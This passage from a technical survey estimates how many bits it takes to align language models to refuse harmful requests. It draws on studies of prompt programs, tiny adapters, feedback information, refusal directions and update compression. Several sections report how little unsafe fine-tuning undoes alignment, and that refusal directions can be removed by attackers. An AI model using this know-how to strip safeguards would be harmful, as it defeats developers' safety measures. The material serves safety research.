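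Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the target score belongs in the definition. A model can reach a high score with very few bits and still need far more to reach its best one, as their GSM8K curve shows. The reply works, but it supports a weaker claim than the original. A short program may also do more than change a model's format. The 10 million bits for IFEval are 1.25 megabytes, enough for about 200,000 words of plain text, and a program of that length could teach a model a good deal.

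Chen, Perin and colleagues object on different grounds. They define superficial knowledge as what a model gains when only its output layer, the last linear map from internal activity to token scores, is trained. This training was not enough on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, so they conclude that alignment goes deeper. Vergara-Browne and colleagues repeated this kind of training on Olmo3 7B and found that it gave neither short programs nor high scores. The length is unsurprising, because an output layer has a row for every token in the vocabulary, which comes to about 410 million numbers with 100,000 tokens and a width of 4,096. The objection concerns where in the network a change has to occur, and the number of bits does not settle that, because a few hundred bits of prompt can change the activity of every layer.

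### Running the procedure on refusal

None of these experiments measured a safety task. Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest using their method to measure how much releasing a model's weights shortens the path to a dangerous capability. A developer of an aligned model wants to know how many bits it takes to make the model decline a request, and the same procedure, with some changes, should be able to measure this.

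An experimenter would begin with a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, and set separate limits on compliance and over-refusal. A model from the end of the first stage of pretraining is a safer base than a later one, because later stages may include conversations in which an assistant refuses, and θ would then already contain some of the behaviour. Ordinary web text may contain such conversations too.

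The shortest candidate is a prompt program with the 62-character instruction from the previous section. If the instruction is 13 tokens long and the model gives each token a probability of 1/16, it compresses to 52 bits, and the script brings the program to 3,756 bits. The experimenter would then add examples to the prompt, train on between 8 and 32,768 requests with suitable replies, and train adapters of several sizes. The final scores should come from prompts not used to build the programs. A run that starts from the aligned model serves as a check, since its curve should be almost flat.

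A prompt might well be enough to make the model refuse plain harmful requests, which would put this kind of refusal below 4,000 bits on this machine. Resistance to jailbreaks probably takes more, because a base model that follows an instruction to refuse may also follow a later instruction to stop refusing. Both guesses are based on tasks unrelated to safety.

### How many bits feedback can supply

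The information that goes into alignment training gives another bound. In preference training, a person typically sees two answers and marks the better one. That choice has two outcomes, so it carries at most 1 bit, and 100,000 comparisons carry at most 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes.

The true figure is usually lower. If the receiver can already predict 90% of the choices, each one adds about 0.47 bits. Labelling errors also lower the figure. If labellers pick the wrong answer at random a quarter of the time, each label carries at most 0.19 bits about the right one.

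When the model itself wrote the answers, the prompts and feedback help bound the size of the update. A receiver with the base model, the prompts, the training software and its random seed can regenerate every answer and repeat the training if told which answer won each comparison. The update therefore takes no more bits than the software, the prompts and the choices together. If people or another model wrote the answers, the receiver also needs their text, and one long answer can contain more bits than hundreds of choices.

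The same count applies to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) point out that marking k attempts at a problem right or wrong supplies at most k bits. In their GSM8K runs, the model made 4 attempts at each of 7,500 problems on each of three passes through the set, so the rewards carried at most 90,000 bits. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on written solutions, supplies far more bits, but many of them concern wording that doesn't affect the score. Morris and colleagues suggest that a small adapter has to use capacity on those details too, because nothing in the training signal marks them as irrelevant.

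Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize*, tested this difference directly. They trained the same small adapter on three-digit addition with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at each prompt. Both methods raised the model's accuracy from 77% to about 94%. They then measured how many fewer bits the trained model needed to encode its training answers than comparable unseen ones, and subtracted the same gap for adapters trained on other sums. By this measure, the adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 examples with supervised fine-tuning, and about 57 with GRPO. These figures leave out whatever the adapters learned about addition in general, so they don't measure how many bits the skill takes.

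The limit of one bit per reward mattered most in a second experiment, where the training data contained random codes that the model could not work out from the question. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the bits in the two-digit codes, while GRPO stored none. Even for a code that appeared 64 times, at most 10 of the model's 1,536 attempts were correct, so it received almost no reward to learn from. GRPO did store some of what it was rewarded for in the addition task, where the model often produced the right answer unaided.

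Refusal could resemble either case, depending on the base model. If the base model declines a harmful request once in 1,000 attempts, the reward for each attempt carries only about 0.011 bits on average, and learning would be slow. Training first on some written refusals would make refusals common enough for rewards to reinforce. Tan and colleagues did not test refusals, so this too is an inference.

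### Thirteen trained parameters

Morris and colleagues also raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91% by training just 13 parameters, stored in 26 bytes. With 120 parameters, the model reached 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%.

Ordinary LoRA cannot go this low, because even at rank 1 it trains about 3 million parameters in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The new method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

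W′ = W + U Σ (v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + v_uP_u) Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and are its strongest output directions, the strengths of those directions, and the matching input directions. Each P is a small, fixed random matrix. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, which all the matrices in the model can share.

The model uses more than 26 bytes of knowledge, even though its 13 trained parameters fit in that space. A receiver computes U, Σ and V from weights it already has, and generates the random matrices from a seed. The 26 bytes select one of at most 2^208 possible updates, and each update acts through the billions of numbers in the frozen model. Morris and colleagues similarly suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model and only the style has to change, for example towards longer answers.

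Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been through its developer's post-training, so the 26 bytes measure a step from a trained assistant, not from a base model. The size of that step is also uncertain. In another set of runs, with a different set-up and harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before this training, and 13 parameters raised it to 91.8%. Some of the 15-point gain may therefore come from producing answers in the expected form. That can't be the whole explanation, because in this second set of runs the average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, against 55.2% for full fine-tuning.

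Other models responded less. Llama needed about 500 parameters to reach 85% on GSM8K, and training fewer than five barely improved its score. Morris and colleagues note that Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would make the useful change easier to select. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters to get close to their best scores. All the tasks were mathematical. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' method would also count the code that applies the adapter, which is probably many times longer than 208 bits.

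Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, extended the approach to programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a large adapter on Qwen3.5-4B and then taught a small TinyLoRA adapter to imitate it. With each number rounded to one of five levels, which takes about 2.3 bits, the small adapters kept 84 to 97% of the large ones' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible. Training the small adapters directly with reinforcement learning worked less well. A search with many parameters can thus find behaviour that takes few bits to write down, so the size of the update a developer trained is weak evidence of the size needed.

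Short descriptions have a further use. Suppose a code of b bits does well on m training prompts, with n sampled answers to each. With probability at least 1 − η,

true accuracy ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) · √[(b ln 2 + 2 ln b + ln(2/η)) / (2m)].

The guarantee works because there are few short codes, so it is unlikely that any of them does well on many prompts by luck. The memorized list discussed earlier, with 1,000 answers for 1,000 prompts, has a penalty of about 60 percentage points at η = 0.05, even with unlimited samples, so the formula guarantees almost nothing about it. A program of 4,358 bits that passes a million prompts has a penalty of about 4 points. For Zhu and colleagues' mathematics adapter, a penalty of 7 to 8 points with 456,285 problems corresponds to a size of roughly 6,500 to 8,400 bits, or about a kilobyte.

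The guarantee covers only new prompts from the same distribution as the training prompts. A developer could use it to certify that a model refuses ordinary harmful requests, but it would not cover a new kind of jailbreak.

### A lower bound from Fano's inequality

Everything so far gives upper bounds on the number of bits. In *The Alignment Bottleneck*, Cao (2025) approaches the problem from below, studying how well any learner can do when human feedback carries limited information. Suppose a person's intentions are one of M equally likely targets. They pass through two stages, from values to a judgement and from the judgement to a label. Neither stage can add information, so the label carries at most κ bits about the target, where κ is the smaller of the two stages' capacities.

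Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then says that any method of guessing the target fails with probability at least 1 − (κ + 1)/log2 M. If the right action has no loss and every mistaken identification leads to a loss of at least g, the average loss R satisfies

R ≥ g · (1 − (κ + 1)/log2 M).

With about a million targets (M = 2^20), feedback that carries 10 bits and g = 1, the loss is at least 0.45. To reduce it to 0.05, the feedback must carry at least 18 bits. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula, and Cao concludes that more labels alone cannot overcome the limit.

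Cao's mathematics is sound, but the conclusion assumes that each label concerns a freshly drawn target, which is seldom true of alignment training. Under that assumption, a thousand labels give one hint about each of a thousand intentions. A developer usually collects many labels about one fixed policy, so the information can add up. If each label carries 1 bit, the 18 bits above require at least 18 labels, which is few enough to collect easily. Cao's conclusion would apply to errors that all the labellers share, since no number of labels corrects those.

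The bound also needs targets far enough apart that an action suited to one is clearly wrong for all the others. Cao requires checking this condition for each task. Real policies overlap heavily, since nearly all refuse to help a poisoner. The bound can be weak even in Cao's own example of ranking, where two rankings of 10 items may differ on only 1 of 45 pairs, which makes g equal to 1/45. The bound would then guarantee a loss of only about 2% for a learner with no feedback.

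Pretraining weakens the bound further. The calculation treats all M targets as equally likely, but a base model has been trained on a great deal of text about what people value, and it could rule out most of the targets before any feedback arrives. Nobody has measured κ for human labellers, so the theorem can't yet be used to calculate a number for any actual model. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (Nixon, 2026) proves a related minimum for communication between agents with unequal memory, but tests it only in small artificial environments.

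A counting argument comes closer to a lower bound on L. Suppose a developer could choose independently whether to refuse or allow each of 20 kinds of request, and the test is strict enough to distinguish all 2^20 resulting policies. Each policy then needs its own code. Since there are fewer than 2^17 codes shorter than 17 bits, at least seven policies in eight take 17 bits or more, whatever the base model. This doesn't give a lower bound for any particular policy, so the one the developer chose could still have a very short code given the base model.

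### Elasticity under further training

If alignment takes few bits to add, it may also take few to remove. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, describe a tendency they call elasticity, in which further training pushes an aligned model back towards its pretrained behaviour. Their theorem treats a model as a compressor of its training data. It involves a large pretraining set D₁, a much smaller alignment set D₂ and a still smaller set D₃ of new data. As D₃ grows, compression of both earlier sets gets worse, but it does so faster for D₂ by a factor of the order of

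k = |D₁| / |D₂|.

This is because, under the theorem, the model divides its limited capacity among datasets in proportion to their size. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs in series, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. SmolLM3 had about 32 terabytes of pretraining data and 150 gigabytes of post-training data, so k would be around 200, although the theorem doesn't specify the constant factor.

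The proof assumes that the model compresses all the data jointly and that the data follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses account for much of the total. Ji and colleagues call the choice of distribution their main theoretical limitation. Joint compression is also a simplification, since developers train on datasets one after another and can give a small dataset a large influence through repetition or a higher learning rate.

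Their experiments support the tendency more strongly than the exact ratio. In one, they saved three successive checkpoints during fine-tuning and trained each on the outputs of the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs always gave a lower training loss than the reverse, across three models and three datasets. Some gaps were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the outputs of earlier checkpoints may simply be easier to predict.

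In an experiment closer to the question of safety, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe replies, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe replies started out safer, but they deteriorated faster and were less safe after the unsafe training. The initial drop in safety was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. The unsafe examples give an upper bound on the bits needed to undo the safe behaviour, just as a data program gives an upper bound on the bits needed to create it.

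The theorem does not predict the effect of quantization. It describes training on a new dataset, which moves the weights in whichever direction fits the new examples. Rounding moves each weight to a nearby level without using any data, so the ratio k does not affect the size or direction of the error. A model could lose its refusals after training on a few hundred unsafe examples but keep them when quantized to 4 bits per weight.

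## Converting a low-rank safety update into bits

Most of the small adapters described so far taught mathematics, but low-rank updates can also teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The size of such an update is an upper bound on the bits that this part of aligned behaviour takes. Two findings from 2024 made low rank look promising for safety. Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses. Wei and colleagues reported that the weights critical to safety tend to lie in a low-rank subspace, one with few independent directions.

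### Small updates that make a model refuse

In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, on harmful requests paired with refusals. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at reasoning. Rank-1 adapters on the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention layers, achieved comparable safety and kept scores in mathematics, science and programming close to the originals. Some scores dropped slightly, such as the 14B model's in programming. Raising the rank on that model brought no clear improvement.

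Each MLP layer in these models has three weight matrices, called gate, up and down. Adapting only the up matrices worked about as well as adapting all three, and adapting them in just 16 of the 14B model's 48 layers, all in the middle, was nearly as good. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) also places refusal in the MLP layers and the middle of the network. Rank 1 applies to each matrix separately, so even the smallest of these adapters has 16 matrices, each with its own column and row, rather than one direction for the whole model.

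The benchmarks covered plain harmful requests but not jailbreaks or harmless requests that sound dangerous. A model that refused nearly everything would have low reasoning scores, but a milder tendency to over-refuse might not affect them noticeably.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested jailbreaks in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*. They compared rank-8 adapters with full fine-tuning, using the same 4,000 jailbreak prompts with safe replies for both.

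| Model | Training | Jailbreaks that succeed (WildJailbreak) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Mathematics (MATH-500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| | Full | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| | Rank 8 | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| | Full | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| | Rank 8 | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
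| | Full | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| | Rank 8 | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

MMLU offers four choices per question, so a model that guesses should get about 25%. Llama scored 9.3% after full fine-tuning, which suggests that it was declining to answer, and Mou and colleagues found frequent refusals of harmless requests when they read the outputs. The adapters avoided most of this damage. Changing the rank had only a slight effect, but changing the training method had a large one. A rank-8 adapter trained with direct preference optimization instead of written refusals reduced Qwen's jailbreak rate only to 29.4%.

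All three were chat models that had already had alignment training. The adapters therefore show how many bits it takes to strengthen the alignment of such a model, and building the same behaviour from a base model could take more.

Low-rank training doesn't always preserve other skills. Xue and Mirzasoleiman also trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model, to refuse, and the adapter no longer gave a good trade-off between safety and instruction following. They explain this with a linear model of learning. If an adapter's rank exceeds what refusal needs by Δ, the loss on the original skill is at most about

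C · Δ / d,

where C is a constant and d measures how many directions the skill uses. With three ranks too many, the bound is 19% of C when d is 15.5 but only 2.5% when d is 118.5. They suggest that reasoning uses many directions and instruction following fewer.

Mou and colleagues' results fit this explanation poorly. Their rank-8 adapters worked on chat models too, and Qwen2.5-7B's score for open-ended conversation fell only from 7.65 to 7.64 out of 10. The failure may have had more to do with the other model's small size. Neither study measured d for instruction following.

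Liang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing*, used no gradient training at all. They wanted models that refuse harmful requests in English to refuse them in other languages too. They picked out MLP neurons that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones, and recorded how these neurons respond in English. They then solved for the weight change ΔW that minimizes

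‖X_harm ΔW − D‖² + γ‖X_safe ΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖², subject to rank(ΔW) ≤ r.

Here X_harm and X_safe hold the layer's inputs for harmful and harmless requests, and D is the gap between the neurons' current responses to harmful requests and their English responses. The first term closes the gap, the second limits how much the responses to harmless requests change, and the third keeps the update small. The problem has an exact solution that a computer can find in one pass.

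On Llama-3.2-1B, the edit cut unsafe replies across eight languages from 28.3% to 17.5%. Ranks between 4 and 512 all gave between 14.9% and 17.5%, with no steady trend, so four directions per edited matrix seem to be enough. Unsafe replies fell from 61 to 27 out of 313 in Chinese but rose from 109 to 115 in Hebrew. Accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU stayed at about 27%, but guessing would score about the same, so the test could hardly have detected any damage to general knowledge. On Qwen2.5-3B, which scored well above chance, accuracy fell from 47.2% to 44.9%.

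The edit can also be described briefly without using its low rank. As with the data programs described earlier, a receiver can recompute ΔW from the model, the requests and the algorithm. Likewise, Mou and colleagues' 4,000 training examples would take 1 MB in total if each compressed to 2,000 bits. A rank-8 adapter on every matrix of an 8B model, at 16 bits per number, would take many times more.

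### Refusal directions and safety subspaces

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones, which are sets of directions that all control refusal, with up to five dimensions in every model tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Steering a model along any of the 11 directions still produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

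In a model with a width of 4,096, one direction stored at 16 bits per number takes 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, or about 8 KB. Five directions take 41 KB and eleven take 90 KB. These directions act on a refusal mechanism that alignment training has already built, so their sizes don't bound the number of bits needed to make a base model refuse, unless the base model has such a mechanism too.

A base model may already have a weak refusal mechanism. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) searched three base models for refusal circuits, which are small sets of MLP neurons that can produce refusals on their own. Before any alignment training, Llama-3-8B refused 48% of a set of harmful requests. It refused all of them when every MLP neuron was switched off except a circuit of 0.74% of the neurons, and none when only that circuit was switched off.

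The search may have created some of this behaviour. By Yu and colleagues' definition, Llama-3-8B has 1,048,576 MLP neurons, and specifying which 0.74% to keep in the circuit takes about 66,000 bits. The search chose those neurons so that the circuit would refuse and the rest of the model would comply. A rule such as "refuse everything" takes only 136 bits as text, so the choice of neurons has ample room to encode one. But the circuits also worked on requests from a different dataset, and switching off random neurons did much less harm than switching off the circuit. Circuits from separate searches shared 26% of their combined neurons, compared with about 0.4% for random sets of that size. That overlap is far above chance, but it is low enough that refusal evidently doesn't have a unique location.

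The number of directions also depends on the training data. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) presents evidence that training on refusals with similar openings produces a nearly one-dimensional refusal representation, which an attacker can remove more easily. More varied openings can spread the change over more directions and weaken the attack. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's training replies all began with the same thought, "I should not answer this question!" That uniformity may partly explain why rank 1 worked for them, and a model that refuses in more varied ways might need a larger update.

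In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues dispute the idea of a separate safety subspace. They studied base and aligned versions of five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They computed the alignment update for each pair and found the update's strongest directions. They also trained the base models on safe replies alone to get an update more specific to safety.

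To test whether the strongest alignment directions were specific to safety, they then fine-tuned the aligned models on mathematics problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. The directions mattered no more for harmful training than for mathematics. They captured about the same share of both updates as random directions did. Changes along them had larger effects than changes along random directions, but on mathematical skill as well as harmfulness. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions strongly influence behaviour in general.

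In a second experiment, the researchers tried to filter out harm. They fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful replies, then removed the part of the update along the alignment directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in mathematics. Removing random directions instead hurt mathematics less and reduced harm at least as much.

To look for a safety subspace elsewhere in the weights, they compared the updates with one another. Let Q_V and Q_W hold the main directions of two updates, k_V and k_W in number. The overlap is

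‖Q_Vᵀ Q_W‖² / min(k_V, k_W),

which is 1 if one set of directions contains the other and 0 if the two are perpendicular. One might expect alignment and harmful training to overlap most, since both change safety, in opposite directions. Instead, the mathematics and harmful updates usually had the greatest overlap. With the update trained only on safe replies, the greatest overlap was with mathematics. Safety training by direct preference optimization gave the same results. The models' internal activity showed no separate safety region either, since two sets of harmful prompts didn't consistently overlap more with each other than with mathematics prompts.

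This result is good evidence against defences that protect a few directions and assume that safety depends on them. It is weaker evidence against a small refusal mechanism, because the overlap measure averages over many directions. If two sets of activity each have 100 main directions and share 99 of them, their overlap is 0.99, even if the remaining direction determines whether the model refuses.

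Mou and colleagues describe their safety subspace as nearly perpendicular to the original model. This need not contradict Ponkshe and colleagues, who compared the safety update with other updates rather than with the original weights. An update can be nearly perpendicular to the original weights and still share directions with an update for mathematics. LoRA training normally starts from random input directions, which may explain part of Mou and colleagues' result, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions have a typical cosine of only about 0.016. It can't explain all of it, because adapters for finance and programming overlapped more with the original weights than the safety adapter did.

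The dispute over whether safety shares directions with other skills matters less for the description length than for a codec that allocates extra bits to safety alone. A short code can change directions that safety shares with every other skill, because the receiver already has the base model and the code doesn't have to describe what else those directions do.

### Measuring rank against noise

Rank-1 training shows that a small update can work. Some researchers instead measure the rank of updates from ordinary training, hoping that a low rank will show that alignment is a small change. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) demonstrates that the result depends heavily on the measure.

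The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a matrix are the strengths of its independent directions. An update from full fine-tuning normally has no singular value of exactly zero, so its strict rank is the maximum. Softer measures of rank discount weak directions to different degrees. Let q_i be σ_i divided by the sum of all the singular values, and let p_i, the direction's energy, be σ_i² divided by the sum of all their squares.

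The table shows four such measures for an invented matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 singular values of 1. The last two columns give Altaf's averages, as percentages of the maximum rank, for Qwen2.5-0.5B after fine-tuning on 10,000 instruction examples and for pure noise.

| Measure | Definition | Invented matrix | Qwen update | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold count | number of σ_i that are at least 0.01σ₁ | 100 | 97.3% | 99.6% |
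| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σ q_i ln q_i) | 88 | 81.6% | 92.8% |
| Energy rank | fewest directions that hold 90% of the energy | 81 | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | Σσ_i² / σ₁² | 2 | 9.7% | 43.6% |

The Qwen update looks almost like noise by the threshold count, but its stable rank is 4.5 times lower than that of noise. Both measures correctly describe a matrix with a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

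A stable rank is therefore hard to interpret without the value for a noise matrix of the same size. Xue and Mirzasoleiman call the updates from full fine-tuning of their 14B model relatively high in rank, since the stable rank was around 40 to 100 in most layers. That is many directions compared with a stable rank of 1, but a square noise matrix with the model's width of 5,120 has a stable rank of about 1,280, so the updates are highly concentrated compared with noise.

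This concentration is not specific to alignment. Altaf trained the same Qwen model on Wikipedia articles and on Python code, with the same number of tokens, and obtained stable ranks of 9.3% and 9.4%, against 9.7% for instruction data. On SmolLM2-360M, the three kinds of data gave different values, but instruction data fell between the other two. Wikipedia text with its words shuffled gave the most concentrated update on both models, although it contains little to learn beyond word frequencies.

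Altaf trained the Qwen model with direct preference optimization on 10,000 pairs of answers, then repeated the run as a control with the labels swapped in a random half of the pairs. On new pairs, the first model favoured the better answer 65% of the time and the second did so 51% of the time, which is chance. The stable ranks of the two updates were almost the same, at 5.3% and 5.5%, even though only the first had learned preferences.

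Updates with the same rank can also differ in whether the model still works. The real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B raises the base model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 59.5% to 64.5%. Altaf built another update with the same singular values but random directions, and adding it to the base model lowered the score to 5.8%. All four measures depend only on singular values, so they are identical for the two updates.

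A low-rank update therefore doesn't show that alignment takes few bits. A low stable rank doesn't necessarily let a sender drop the weaker directions. In the invented matrix, the stable rank is 2, but the top two directions hold only 51% of the energy. In the Qwen3-0.6B update, the directions beyond the stable rank held 59% of the energy, and deleting them lowered the score on a sample of GSM8K problems by 4.2 points. A high rank doesn't prove that the behaviour takes many bits either, since full fine-tuning can change many directions that the behaviour doesn't need. And if updates for Wikipedia and for instructions have similar shapes, the shape isn't specific to alignment.

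Altaf tested instruction and preference data, so extending the result to refusal training is an inference. The result doesn't affect the evidence from rank-1 adapters, which depends on whether the small update works. But that evidence doesn't show that alignment is special, because small adapters also work for mathematics, where TinyLoRA needed only 13 trained parameters.

### From rank to file size

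By the earlier formula, a rank-r adapter has r(n_in + n_out) parameters for each matrix. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, each with seven linear matrices. The query and output matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, the key and value matrices 4,096 by 1,024, and the three MLP matrices 4,096 by 14,336. At rank 1, a layer therefore takes

2 × 8,192 + 2 × 5,120 + 3 × 18,432 = 81,920 parameters,

and 32 layers take 2,621,440. This is about 2,660 times fewer than the 7 billion weights in the matrices themselves. At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 5.2 MB, and at 2 bits each, about 0.66 MB.

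| Adapter for Llama-3.1-8B | Parameters | At 16 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 8, all seven matrices | 20,971,520 | 41.9 MB | 5.2 MB |
| Rank 1, all seven matrices | 2,621,440 | 5.2 MB | 0.66 MB |
| Rank 1, three MLP matrices | 1,769,472 | 3.5 MB | 0.44 MB |
| Rank 1, up matrix only | 589,824 | 1.2 MB | 0.15 MB |
| Rank 1, up matrix in 16 layers | 294,912 | 0.59 MB | 0.07 MB |

The third row describes the adapter that Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained on their 8B reasoning model, which has the same dimensions as Llama-3.1-8B. If storing the adapter at 16 bits per weight doesn't change its behaviour, 3.5 MB, or about 28 million bits, is an upper bound on the number of bits needed to make that model refuse plain harmful requests. They tested the last two configurations only on the 14B model, so those rows are extrapolations for Llama. The 2-bit sizes are only arithmetic and leave out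 the scales that a quantizer needs. They become upper bounds only if the model still refuses with the rounded adapter.

A sparse update can be much larger than a low-rank one, even if it changes few weights. Yu and colleagues trained only the weights in a refusal circuit, under 1% of the model, and got safer models on average than ordinary alignment training produced. But 1% of 8 billion weights is 80 million numbers, which take 160 MB at 16 bits each. The update must also record which weights changed.

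### How many bits an adapter can hold

A file's size measures how much space its numbers take, but training may not be able to store that much information in them. Tan and colleagues, whose addition experiments were discussed earlier, also measured how much it can store. They trained adapters to memorize sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token therefore carries 11 bits and each sequence 704, and knowledge of language doesn't help predict the tokens.

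After training, the model's own predictions serve as a code for the sequences. If a sequence x now takes ℓ(x) bits, the adapter has memorized

m(x) = max(0, 704 − ℓ(x)) bits.

The stored information is the sum over all training sequences. The total stops growing once the data exceed what the adapter can hold, so the largest total across several dataset sizes is its capacity. As a check, new random sequences showed almost no memorized bits. The results below are for a small model with 2.2 million weights, after the longest training runs.

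| What was trained | Trained parameters | Stored bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.95 |
| Rank 16, all matrices | 197,000 | 3.40 |
| Rank 5, MLP matrices | 38,000 | 3.06 |
| Rank 3, all matrices | 37,000 | 2.99 |
| Rank 1, all matrices | 12,000 | 2.39 |
| Rank 8, attention matrices | 37,000 | 2.03 |

The adapters were trained with 32-bit parameters, so the retrievable information they held was at most about a tenth of their nominal size. The MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter with almost the same number of parameters, and more than four times as much on Qwen2.5-0.5B. This may be because an MLP adapter changes a token's representation directly, while an attention adapter works through averages over earlier tokens.

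The frozen model's knowledge did not increase the adapter's storage capacity. An adapter on a randomly initialized model at first stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scale was too small to express confident predictions. Adding one trainable number to adjust the scale raised the figure to 3.23, above the 2.96 for a pretrained model with the same adjustment. Pretraining matters for refusal because the adapter can use the model's understanding of requests, but that understanding does not help it store random tokens.

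On the larger pretrained models, rank-1 adapters stored 2.0 bits per adapter parameter for Qwen2.5-1.5B and up to 2.5 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, and both figures were still rising when training stopped. If the same range held for Llama-3.1-8B, its 2,621,440-parameter rank-1 adapter could hold 5.2 to 6.6 million bits, or 0.66 to 0.82 MB. This is a rough estimate because Tan and colleagues measured no model above 1.5 billion weights.

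Two unrelated calculations have now given 0.66 MB. One gives the length of a file that stores each number in 2 bits, and the other estimates how much arbitrary data training could store in an adapter, whatever the precision of its numbers. Neither gives the number of bits that refusal uses, because an adapter that can hold 5 million bits may hold fewer about refusal.

How much of an adapter's capacity training fills depends on the data and the method. In the addition experiment, the adapter had 2.2 million parameters, enough for over 4 million bits at 2 bits each. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning each used less than 0.01% of that capacity to store details of their examples. Supervised training stores far more when the answers are unpredictable. An eight-digit number carries 26.4 bits, and the adapter stored 4.5 bits when the number appeared once in the training data and 23.8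 bits when it appeared 16 times. Reinforcement learning stored none of the number's bits, as with the shorter codes described earlier.

An adapter trained on written refusals may likewise store details of their wording as well as the rule for when to refuse, so even an exact count of its stored bits could overstate how many the behaviour requires. None of these studies made such a count for refusal. If an adapter only reproduced the effect of the 62-character instruction to refuse harmful requests, specifying its contribution to behaviour would take at most 496 bits, about one ten-thousandth of what a rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B could probably hold.

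## Compressing the update until the behaviour is lost

A more direct way to find out how much of an update a behaviour needs is to compress the update in steps and check each time whether the behaviour is still there. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *BitDelta*, went as far as one bit per weight. Their method replaces each update matrix with its signs and a single scale,

ΔW ≈ α · sign(ΔW).

The squared error of this approximation is Σ(|ΔW_ij| − α)², which is smallest when α is the average absolute value of the entries. A second step keeps the signs fixed and tunes the scales, one per matrix, so that the compressed model's output scores match the original's on 800 short samples of web text.

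The table gives results for Llama 2 7B Chat. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and MT-Bench rates its conversation out of 10.

| Version | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 38.96 | 13.57 | – |
| Chat model | 45.32 | 22.74 | 6.56 |
| One-bit update, untuned scales | 41.10 | 18.27 | 6.31 |
| One-bit update, tuned scales | 44.95 | 20.24 | 6.47 |
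| Rank-128 update, tuned | 43.32 | 11.83 | 5.85 |

For a matrix of width 4,096, a rank-128 update at 16 bits per number takes exactly as much space as an update with one bit per entry, but the rank-128 update did worse on all three tests. The one-bit update took up 1.24 GB, compared with 13.48 GB for the whole model.

On TruthfulQA, the one-bit update kept 94% of the gain from fine-tuning, and on GSM8K it kept 73%. Liu and colleagues call the losses minimal, and the scores are close, but part of each score was already there in the base model. The update also needed a good base model. With a base rounded to 2 bits per weight, the same kind of update scored 9.72 on GSM8K, which is worse than the original base model without any update.

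Ping, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Delta-CoMe*, tested the one-bit chat model on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. The base model scored 41.7%, the chat model 59.5% and the one-bit version 59.3%. However, picking the safe option from a list is a different skill from refusing a request. Models fine-tuned for mathematics and programming lost more from one-bit compression, and one programming model kept only about 59% of its gain on a standard coding test.

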